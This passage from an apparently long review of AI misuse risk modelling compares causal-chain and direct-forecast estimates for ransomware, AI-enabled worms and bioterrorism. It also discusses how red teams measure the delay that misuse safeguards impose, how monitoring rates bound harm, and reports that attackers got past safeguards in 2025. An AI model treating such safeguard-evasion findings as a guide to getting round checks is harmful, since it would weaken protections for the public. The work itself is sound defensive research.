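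These results strengthen the case for using simulated experts to estimate probabilities when a good baseline exists. They give much weaker support for using them to estimate quantities, or for using them in SaferAI's other eight scenarios. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) study language models as stand-ins for people in behavioural research. They call one approach to showing that such stand-ins are valid "validate-then-simulate", and they find little consensus on what a demonstration of validity requires. SaferAI's procedure is similar in form. It compares human and simulated experts on ransomware, then relies on simulated experts for scenarios as different as state espionage.

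The personas seem to add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware repeat, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas on the same language model, and by 4.8 between language models given the same persona. After the second round, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between language models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between language models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. SaferAI used five personas on a single language model, so repeating its eight untested scenarios with several models would probably reveal more disagreement than adding personas.

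## Forecasting surveys that ask what would happen if AI could do this

SaferAI asks its panels about one factor at a time and then multiplies the answers. Researchers can also ask about the final harm directly. They describe a capability, tell respondents to suppose that AI has it, and ask how likely a certain disaster would be. They then ask the same question for a world in which AI stops improving. Dividing one answer by the other gives the uplift:

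uplift = P(harm | AI has the capability) ÷ P(harm | AI does not improve further)

A panel might estimate a 2 percent chance that ransomware gangs will shut down a national hospital network next year, and a 5 percent chance if AI could find and exploit flaws in hospital software by itself. The uplift is then a factor of 2.5, and the panel can reach it without estimating the number of gangs or modeling the steps of the attack.

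The answer depends on how respondents picture the capability, so researchers often define it as a test result that a laboratory could in principle obtain. Even then, respondents who are told that AI passed a very hard hacking test this year will probably also assume that AI progressed quickly in other ways and that defenders have the same tools. The ratio then measures the combined effect of these changes.

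### Computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI gave many hackers a skill that few people outside the most capable states now have. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and the paper considers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It uses both a causal chain and direct questions about the total, so the two methods can be compared.

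Their main historical cases date from 2017. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea had released the worm WannaCry and Russia had released NotPetya, both of which used those tools. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines and demanded ransoms. It contained an accidental off switch, which a security researcher triggered after seven hours by registering a web address. Russia designed NotPetya to hit Ukraine, but the worm also damaged companies elsewhere and infected perhaps 670,000 machines in all.

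Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the country's losses, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

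Both worms used what they call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one lets an attacker run commands on a distant machine with an administrator's powers, needs no click from the victim, and works on more than ten million machines. Writing one is very hard. The agency's analysts reportedly needed nearly a year for the main exploit behind the 2017 worms, and brokers pay millions of dollars for similar ones. Two large worms appeared soon after the tools became free, which suggests that the exploits had been the main obstacle.

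However, amateurs and criminal gangs could download the same tools, and none of them launched a major worm. They may have run out of time, since most potential victims would have installed the fix within about three months. They may also have lacked other skills. Halstead and Righetti give a professional hacker who works alone and has an elite exploit only an 8 percent chance of being able to build the rest of the worm within a year.

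Survey respondents had to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months. They also had to assume that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments) answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the report's estimates, and they could not discuss the questions with each other. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

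### Direct answers about worms

The first wave included direct questions about 2026. The table shows the median answers. Halstead and Righetti report the chances with AI and the ratios, which together give the baseline chances.

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | 5% |
| The same chance if AI has the capability | 41% | 15% |
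| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI has the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

In both groups' forecasts, the chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triples. Expected damage becomes 4.5 times as large in the experts' forecasts and 3.3 times as large in the superforecasters'. The groups disagree much more about the level of risk than about how many times larger it becomes.

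Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage figures implausible. Between 2009 and 2025, the two major worms caused about $11 billion of damage, or less than $1 billion a year. The respondents' totals are more than ten times as high.

Very unlikely disasters explain much of this difference. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095 percent to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $3 trillion is a typical value in that range, this answer alone adds almost $3 billion a year to expected damage. The median expert gave 20 percent to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $200 million. Few people can tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but here that difference changes expected annual damage by billions of dollars.

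The historical average may also be wrong. If rare disasters cause most of the damage, a short record will usually contain none of the worst ones. Suppose a worm that causes $100 billion in damage has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. That risk adds $1 billion a year to expected damage, but there is an 85 percent chance that 16 years will pass without such a worm.

The form of the question also affected the totals. Halstead and Righetti combined the answers about a $10 billion attack with an assumed damage of $10 billion to $100 billion, which gave a baseline of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Totals from respondents in the same wave therefore differ by a factor of six to ten, depending on the question. Part of the difference arises because the lower totals count only the first attack and leave out damage above $100 billion.

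### The same risk in steps

In the causal chain, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into the five classes of the OC scale. For each class they multiply the probability that its members are able to launch a data-damaging worm by the probability that at least one member would be willing to:

p = capability × willingness

They then use the OR rule to find the probability of at least one attack in a year, and multiply it by the damage:

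expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

They set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. The chain stops at the first major attack, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

Capability has two parts, writing an elite exploit and doing everything else. For an OC3 criminal group, the superforecasters' median answers were 25 percent for the exploit, 50 percent for the rest and 90 percent for willingness. Multiplying them gives 11 percent. The next table repeats this calculation with the baseline medians from all three sets of estimates. Multiplying medians only roughly approximates the full simulation, but it shows the disagreements.

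| Source of the attack | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers (OC1 and OC2) | under 0.1% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea (OC4) | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states (OC5) | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The historical rate is about 13 percent a year. The experts' higher figure comes mostly from a single answer, a 35 percent chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti put that chance at 3 percent. The expert medians come from the second wave, so they represent only four people.

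In the simulation, the new capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The direct answers imply a larger increase, $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters, but these figures cover all attacks in the year.

Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, they might have done better to include a separate factor for the number of attackers. Without one, they have to treat everyone in a class as equally skilled, so "25 percent of hackers can do this" means the same as a 25 percent chance that all of them can. Suppose there are 10,000 hackers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wanting to release a worm this year. At least one almost certainly wants to, so the formula gives a 25 percent chance of an attack. But if 2,500 hackers have the skill, the chance that at least one of those wants to attack is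 92 percent. Survey respondents put the number of OC2 hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so this simplification could make the estimated uplift far too small.

In this chain, the hackers also face obstacles other than writing the exploit. If AI raised their chance of writing one to 25 percent and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, based on Halstead and Righetti's medians. Some respondents took the capability as a sign that AI would help stronger attackers too, which is one reason their direct answers could rise more steeply.

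Neither group expected AI to reach this level until around 2030. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative, but they do not think AI has met their definition, because Anthropic has not publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards. Even after 2026 ends, the estimates for that year can be only partly scored, because the questions depend on hypothetical conditions.

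### An epidemic caused by a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a similar design for an attack that has never happened, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It draws on case studies of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

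His main scenario combines two test results. In a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts also judges that attack plans made with AI's help are satisfactory. The chain then has six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
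- the share whom existing barriers would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

| Righetti's central estimates | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
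| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people becomes 11 times as large, but the chance of an epidemic becomes only about seven times as large. This is because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than people with one. He puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million for people with such a doctorate and 0.03 per million for other science graduates.

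Nobody can measure rates this small, and if they were all ten times too high, expected deaths would be ten times too high as well. The uplift would be unaffected if AI did not change the rates, but Righetti assumes that it doubles them for everyone without the doctorate. Without that assumption, his inputs give a yearly chance of about 0.6 percent instead of 1.0 percent. A laboratory trial can test whether AI makes people more able to produce a virus, but not whether it makes them more willing to use one.

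Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but his figures may have influenced them. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti withheld their own numbers to avoid this.

The remaining difference still matters for policy. Righetti equates his 12,000 additional deaths with about $100 billion in damage, the level that OpenAI's safety framework treats as severe. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $50 billion, which is below that level. But the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in Righetti's, whose 90 percent interval for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

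In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With both compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI systems, the median fell from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

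By these answers, the safeguards would remove more than nine tenths of the added risk, though this figure rests on the respondents' judgement and not on a measurement of how well the safeguards work. Most respondents expected AI to reach the specified level after 2030, but tests run alongside the survey suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

### A forecast with no chain at all

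Forecasters can also estimate harm from AI without specifying a capability or a route to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. One question was how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

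Experts and superforecasters also said that such an event, if it happens, has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall probability of about 31 percent that it happens by then.

Unlike the GovAI studies, the forecast includes accidents as well as deliberate misuse. A train crash that kills 50 people would count if AI caused it, and so would a cyber attack that costs $100 billion. Respondents most often expected cyber attacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by incidents involving military systems. But a developer can't tell from the 62 percent how much of the risk comes from its own systems or which safeguard would reduce it.

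Respondents also compared slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 with slow progress, and a 10 percent chance with rapid progress. For 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Because many capabilities differ between the two scenarios, these forecasts don't isolate the effect of any one capability.

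### Estimating the parts or the total

People disagree about whether SaferAI should estimate harm through a causal chain. The alternative is to show cybersecurity experts everything known about an AI system and ask them how much yearly damage they expect.

Asking experts to estimate the total directly can help because a chain may omit whatever matters most. SaferAI's chain does not link the number of gangs to their success rate. It also holds defences constant, although firms that lose more money may buy better protection, the easiest victims may already have been attacked, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total can allow for these effects and for kinds of attack that nobody has listed.

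Respondents in the worm survey did consider such matters. Several mentioned a dangerous period before defenders catch up, and some expected unskilled attackers to cause massive damage by accident. But respondents can consider a factor and still misjudge its size, and the same survey produced the baseline totals that Halstead and Righetti rejected as implausible. Asking experts directly lets them take more factors into account, but readers can't tell how much weight they gave each one or whether they counted something twice.

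SaferAI could add the missing links to its chain. Its researchers accept that their models are too static, but point out that each added link needs another estimate from experts who already find the questions hard. Poor estimates could be worse than leaving the links out.

SaferAI's main reply is that narrow questions are easier to answer, as experts in its workshops said. The researchers also worry that a broad question would lead each expert to imagine different attackers and victims. However, easier questions don't necessarily get more accurate answers. In the worm survey, some experts gave a state such as North Korea a 1 to 5 percent chance of being able to write elite exploits, while several others put it above 50 percent. Respondents can also misread narrow questions, as Claude and GPT-5.1 did when they counted the probability of a ransom payment twice.

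In experiments published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found that decomposing a problem into parts improved estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities, but often made other estimates worse. Total harm from a new AI capability is uncertain, but such experiments use quantities with known answers and breakdowns known to be correct, whereas a risk model may have the wrong structure. Halstead and Righetti also cite forecasting research in which simple models generally matched or beat complex ones, especially when data were sparse, which is why they kept their own chain short.

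The number of factors matters because errors multiply. Suppose an expert's estimate of each factor is typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. For n factors, the typical error in the product is

2^√n

A product of three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 3.3, and a product of ten by a factor of 9. If the expert's direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of 5, it is less accurate than the product of three estimates but more accurate than the product of ten. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product of three estimates is wrong by a factor of 8.

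Breaking a problem into parts helps most when the parts are better known than the whole, as they were for reactors. It helps less with cyber attacks. To estimate how willing the most capable states are to release a destructive worm, Halstead and Righetti rely partly on NotPetya being the only such case in 26 years, which comes from the same record of attacks they use to estimate the total directly.

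The other dispute is about combining experts' answers, which SaferAI finds easier when the questions are narrow. The objection is that narrow questions may only hide the experts' disagreement. If experts agree on every factor but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and the researchers have settled that question for them by choosing the formula. SaferAI replies that the totals might differ only because the experts picture different scenarios. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate both the factors and the total.

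A total can also hide disagreement. In the worm study, the experts' and superforecasters' baseline answers imply fairly similar chances of an attack, 38 and 26 percent a year. But in the experts' answers nearly all of the risk comes from states, while in the superforecasters' answers almost half comes from criminal groups. The difference matters to a developer because refusals and monitoring may stop less skilled attackers, whereas a capable state might steal the AI system and remove its safeguards.

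A chain is therefore easier to justify for finding where risk arises than for estimating its size. SaferAI would like to collect both chained and direct estimates, and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of its models. Researchers could also show each expert the total implied by their answers. Experts who saw that their answers implied a 38 percent yearly chance of a major worm, about three times the historical rate, could change an answer, reject the formula or explain why they expect more attacks than in the past.

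## How the models treat safeguards, defenders and society's response

SaferAI's experts estimated what ransom gangs could do with unrestricted use of an AI system. Gangs might get this by defeating a commercial system's safeguards or by altering an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Murray and colleagues say their formula could account for safeguards by adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They left this factor out because reports from 2025 suggested that determined attackers could access most capabilities despite safeguards, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

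### Access as a multiplier

In the running example, AI raises the yearly harm from ransom gangs from $10 million to $27 million. If gangs gain access 30 percent of the time, the calculation is

added harm = 0.3 × $17 million = $5.1 million

The total is then $15.1 million. The multiplier has to apply only to the harm AI adds, because gangs that can't use the AI system go back to their old methods. Multiplying the whole $27 million by 0.3 would give $8.1 million, which is less than the harm the gangs caused without AI.

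An average yearly harm of $15.1 million can describe two different situations. If each gang has its own 30 percent chance of access, yearly harm will probably be fairly close to that average. If a single weakness would let in every gang at once, there is a 30 percent chance of $27 million in harm and a 70 percent chance of $10 million. A developer in the second situation needs a plan for what to do if the safeguards fail.

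A single multiplier also underestimates harm when skilled gangs get access more often than others. Suppose 15 of the 150 gangs are highly skilled and would cause $12 million of the added $17 million. If 14 of them gain access, along with 31 of the other 135, the overall rate is still 30 percent. But the added harm is about $12.3 million, more than twice the multiplier's estimate. The multiplier would overestimate the harm if the safeguards mainly let through gangs that do little damage.

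Open-weight models cause a different problem. Suppose gangs can already download a weaker model that adds $12 million a year in harm by itself. The protected system can then add at most another $5 million, and with 30 percent access it adds $1.5 million, bringing the total from AI to $13.5 million. The multiplier gives $5.1 million, which overstates the protected system's contribution and understates the total harm from AI.

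### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

A safeguard may slow an attacker down without blocking access completely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts this delay into expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

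The developer pays a red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long this takes. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would cost a real attacker. The developer then calculates

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage per success, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success among everyone who tries.

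Specialists estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results give the curve for the protected assistant:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time the safeguards add. If a novice does 15 weeks' worth of work with the assistant and the safeguards add another 15 weeks, the chance of success after 30 weeks is the same as it would have been after 15 weeks without safeguards.

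Suppose, with invented figures, that novices make 10 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 10 weeks and half after 30, and the safeguards double the time everything takes.

| Situation | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 30 weeks | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 3% | $20 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 6% | 18% | $120 million |
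| Protected assistant | 2% | 10% | $60 million |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's added harm from $100 million to $40 million. That is equivalent to an access multiplier of 0.4, but here the multiplier comes from a measurement, whereas the biosecurity specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had to judge the effect of safeguards without such a test. In the calculation, the safeguards remove 80 percent of the added risk from people who give up after 10 weeks, but only 53 percent from those who persist for 30.

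The other inputs are still expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests with or without safeguards. They accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. For example, it can hire testers more skilled than most novices, so that the measured delay is probably shorter than the one most novices would face. Too much caution would cause repeated false alarms, which would burden developers for no benefit.

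The equation assumes that novices keep struggling with the assistant however much time they lose, which can make safeguards look better than they are. Very strong safeguards could push novices' estimated chance of success below what it would be without any assistant, so the assistant would seem to make the world safer. Real novices could give up on it and work alone. An analyst can correct for this by using the higher of the two success curves, with and without the assistant, at each point.

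Safeguards may also weaken after release, when many more people look for gaps in them. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden, complete failure. With their example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold, because attempts take a long time. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would do so before then. But this assumes that news of the failure doesn't attract new attackers, and attacks that take only days would leave no margin.

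The safety case covers only novices who use an assistant through the developer's service. Specialists have to establish separately that the assistant doesn't add much risk in other ways, such as by helping experienced attackers. The calculation does not apply to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

### Treating the whole deployed system as the source of risk

Jackson and colleagues point out that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards and current threats. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, builds this into the definition of every factor. R-BED, or Risk-Based Evaluability Design, deals with a "configured system", meaning an AI model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. For harm that begins with a technical failure, the formula is

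expected loss = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

A is the configured system, F is a failure, H is harm that follows despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. The result is a loss per use of the system, such as per customer session.

Srivastava illustrates this with a fictional software agent that fails in 4 percent of sessions. Without an independent check on its actions, 80 percent of failures cause harm, with an average severity of 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. With a check outside the AI model, only 1 percent of failures cause harm. Their average severity rises to 70 units, because the harms that get past the check are the larger ones, but the expected loss falls nearly seventyfold, to 0.028 units. A test of the agent's failure rate would not detect this improvement, because the agent still fails in 4 percent of sessions.

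The framework treats misuse separately:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, safeguards) × E[S | success]

The probability of an attempt depends on the system and its safeguards, whereas Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed. If ransom gangs hear that a system is well protected, some may not try it. Srivastava concludes that a test result holds only for the version of the system and the amount of effort the testers used.

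Srivastava also warns against assuming that safeguards fail independently. In the running example, suppose the developer adds a second safeguard that also fails 30 percent of the time, and a gang must defeat both. If the failures are independent, access falls to 9 percent and the added harm to about $1.5 million. If both safeguards fail in the same cases, access stays at 30 percent and the added harm at $5.1 million. A cautious developer would use the higher figure unless there was evidence of independence.

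For monitoring, the share of harm that remains is

1 − d × t × c

where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t is the chance of acting in time once it is detected, and c is the chance that the action contains it. If these are 80, 70 and 70 percent, monitoring prevents about 39 percent of the harm, about half of what the detection rate alone might suggest. The formula assumes that detected failures are as dangerous as undetected ones. If the monitor mostly catches harmless failures, more than 61 percent of the harm remains.

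R-BED applies to accidents and to harm from systems that work as intended, so its scope is broader than that of the misuse models. But its example figures are all invented, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method. It specifies what a developer would need to measure, and some of those measurements are demanding. For example, to be 95 percent confident that a safeguard fails less than 1 percent of the time, a developer needs 299 independent trials without a failure.

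### How attackers, firms and governments react

The safeguards above are the AI developer's. Other people also react once attacks become easier, which changes the factors in SaferAI's formula.

| Reaction | Factor affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable attacks attract new gangs | Number of actors | Up |
| Firms improve security after losses | Probability of success | Down |
| Firms prepare to recover faster | Harm per success | Down |
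| Defenders use AI to find and fix flaws | Probability of success | Down, if firms install the fixes |
| Gangs change tactics to get around new defences | Probability of success | Up |
| Police arrest gang members | Number of actors | Down |
| Gangs limit their activity to avoid the police | Attempts per actor | Down |

Attackers consider how much they could gain from a break-in as well as how easy it would be. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on organisations that are slow to improve their security, cites Cormac Herley's conclusion that attackers choose victims they are likely to profit from if they get in. If AI made it easier to break into firms that have little worth stealing, the number of attacks on them might hardly change. Attacks on richer firms could increase even if AI made those attacks only slightly more likely to succeed.

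SaferAI left out improvements in defence partly because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Even if they are right, their estimates will become less reliable as defenders catch up. Gangs also change their methods. Murray and colleagues describe how Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both stealing and encrypting files, increasingly just steals them. If the gangs in the running example did the same, the encryption step would drop out of the chain, and better backups would do little to stop them.

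The effect of defenders' AI depends on how much they use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses earlier research in which small increases in overall investment tend to help attackers when investment is low. At that level, defenders probably haven't found the flaw that an attacker finds. With enough investment, defenders could plausibly find every flaw in their systems. But this helps only firms that make the investment, and many slower firms may not.

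SaferAI's formula has no separate factor for government action. Its simulated experts' estimates of the number of attempts already account for police attention, so adding a factor for policing could count it twice. Governments can also help defenders. Clymer and colleagues mention the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as an example of using AI to find and fix flaws quickly. In their formula, such measures would lower an attempt's chance of success, with or without AI, or the damage it does. They would not change how long it takes to get past an assistant's safeguards.

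### Models in which both sides respond

Some recent models use game theory to calculate these reactions. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) ÷ [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests, a is the attacker's investment, and d is the defender's. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, which raises h(a), and makes the defender's AI less effective, which lowers δ(a). The last term, s, reflects how well the defender's AI works in general.

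In the running example, suppose q₀ is 2 percent and AI makes attacks 1.5 times as strong. Without investment in defence, the success rate rises to about 3 percent and yearly harm is about $27 million. A defence with δ(a)ds equal to 0.5 would bring the rate back to 2 percent and reduce the harm to $18 million. If the attackers' AI halves the effectiveness of that defence, the rate is 2.4 percent and the harm is $21.5 million. An analyst who tested the defence only against older attacks would therefore overestimate its benefit.

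Bono finds that more defence can at first lead attackers to invest more in AI, because there is more defence to undermine. In the intermediate case he examines, attackers cut back once defence is strong enough to make further investment unprofitable. If there is only one stable combination of investments, the two sides reach it wherever they start, though it may be expensive for both.

Bono also considers firms that must protect many possible points of entry. If warnings from one point fully inform the defence of the others, adding more points doesn't give the attacker an advantage. If warnings aren't shared and the defender's effort is spread thinly enough, defence at each point becomes almost useless. He argues that firms will spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing warnings, though he doesn't prove this for a whole population of firms. Part of the benefit of private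 protection comes from diverting attackers to other firms. A risk model that covers only the protected firm would count this diversion as a fall in harm, although another firm suffers the loss.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. The defender can spend on finding flaws or on faster repair after a break-in. Faster repair shortens the time the damage lasts and makes break-ins less worthwhile, so the attacker puts in less effort and succeeds less often. In one numerical example, deterring the attacker costs 2.58 units if the defender can invest in both, compared with 3.40 if the speed of repair is fixed. The best plan is to spend only on faster repair when attacks are cheap enough, and to spend nothing extra when they are so expensive that existing defences already deter the attacker.

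*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses an evolutionary game, in which more successful strategies become more common over time. Each player alternates between attacker and defender, and six parameters describe the costs, benefits and effectiveness of attacking and defending. These alternating roles fit national cyber agencies, which both attack and defend, better than they fit ransomware gangs and the firms they extort.

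These games include the reactions that SaferAI's chain lacks, but their results depend on assumed costs and benefits. In Bono's game, investments are abstract levels of AI use, so a firm can't enter its security budget and get an estimate of next year's losses. For now, the games are more useful for deciding which causal links a risk model needs than for estimating their strength.

### Adding time to the chain

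A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so its arrows cannot run from the number of gangs to losses, from losses to defences, and back to the number of gangs. Analysts can avoid the loop by giving each factor a separate node for each year, so that this year's success rate affects next year's number of gangs.

In the running example, suppose AI arrives in the first year, its success attracts 50 new gangs in the second, firms improve their defences in the third, and the new gangs leave in the fourth.

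| Year | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 3% | $18 million |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 3% | $27 million |
| 3 | 150 | 12 | 2% | $18 million |
| 4 | 100 | 12 | 2% | $12 million |

The original estimate of $27 million is right for only one of the four years, and average annual harm is $18.75 million. The worst year would not have happened if the firms had improved their defences a year earlier, and harm would have stayed at $27 million if they had never improved them. An analyst therefore has to estimate how quickly people react as well as how strongly.

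The extra detail requires many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of factors, from 10 pairs for five factors to 45 for ten. Modelling four factors over four years takes 16 nodes, which form 120 pairs. Analysts could instead simulate individual attackers and defenders, or keep a simple static model and replace it often. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the small, underfunded groups doing this work could keep up with new and changing risks.

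## How far the results depend on assumptions

Letting firms and gangs react lowered the estimated harm by the ransom gangs from $27 million a year to an average of $18.75 million. Other choices can change the estimate much more. The result depends on the factor values, the dependence between steps, the rule for combining experts' estimates, and the choice of scenarios and structure. The ranges that experts give cover only uncertainty about the factor values.

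### Uncertain factor values

Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in one changes the total by the same proportion. If the gangs make 24 attempts a year instead of 12, harm doubles, whatever the other values are. Some factors are more uncertain than others. If the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 2 to 4 percent, yearly harm is between $18 million and $36 million. If the number of gangs could be anywhere from 50 to 500, yearly harm is between $9 million and $90 million.

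This check looks only at the ends of each range. Murray and colleagues use a fuller measure, Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how much the whole distribution of total harm changes when the analyst learns the value of one factor. In its usual form, the index for factor i is

δᵢ = ½ × average over xᵢ of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy

Here f(y) is the distribution of total harm, and f(y | xᵢ) is the distribution once factor i is known to equal xᵢ. The index is 0 if learning the factor's value doesn't change the distribution of harm, and it approaches 1 as the two distributions overlap less.

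Suppose a simulation gives a 30 percent chance that yearly harm is below $10 million, a 50 percent chance that it is between $10 million and $100 million, and a 20 percent chance that it is higher. If the analyst then learns that there are 500 gangs, these chances change to 5, 45 and 50 percent. The differences are 25, 5 and 30 points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.3. The index for the number of gangs is the average of this result over all the possible numbers.

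SaferAI calculated the index for the four main factors in all nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for the uncertainty in total risk, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute similarly. The Shapley values instead divide the estimated rise in harm among the factors. If every expert agreed that AI triples the number of gangs, for example, that factor would explain much of the rise but almost none of the uncertainty.

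If the finding is right, one good study won't remove most of the uncertainty in the overall estimate. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. The overall estimate is then typically wrong by a factor of 4, and knowing one input exactly would reduce that only to 3.3.

However, SaferAI's sampling may have made the factors look more alike than they are. The computer draws all the factors in a round from one expert, so learning one value can reveal which expert it picked. In the earlier example, where one expert pictured 400 small gangs and another pictured 25 professional ones, learning the number of gangs also reveals the damage per success, so both factors get the same index.

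### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers' chance of success is either 20 percent at every step or 80 percent at every step, depending on how good AI is at this kind of work. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of success is 26 percent, the average of 0.8 percent in the first case and 51.2 percent in the second. Treating the steps as independent, each with an average chance of 50 percent, gives 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

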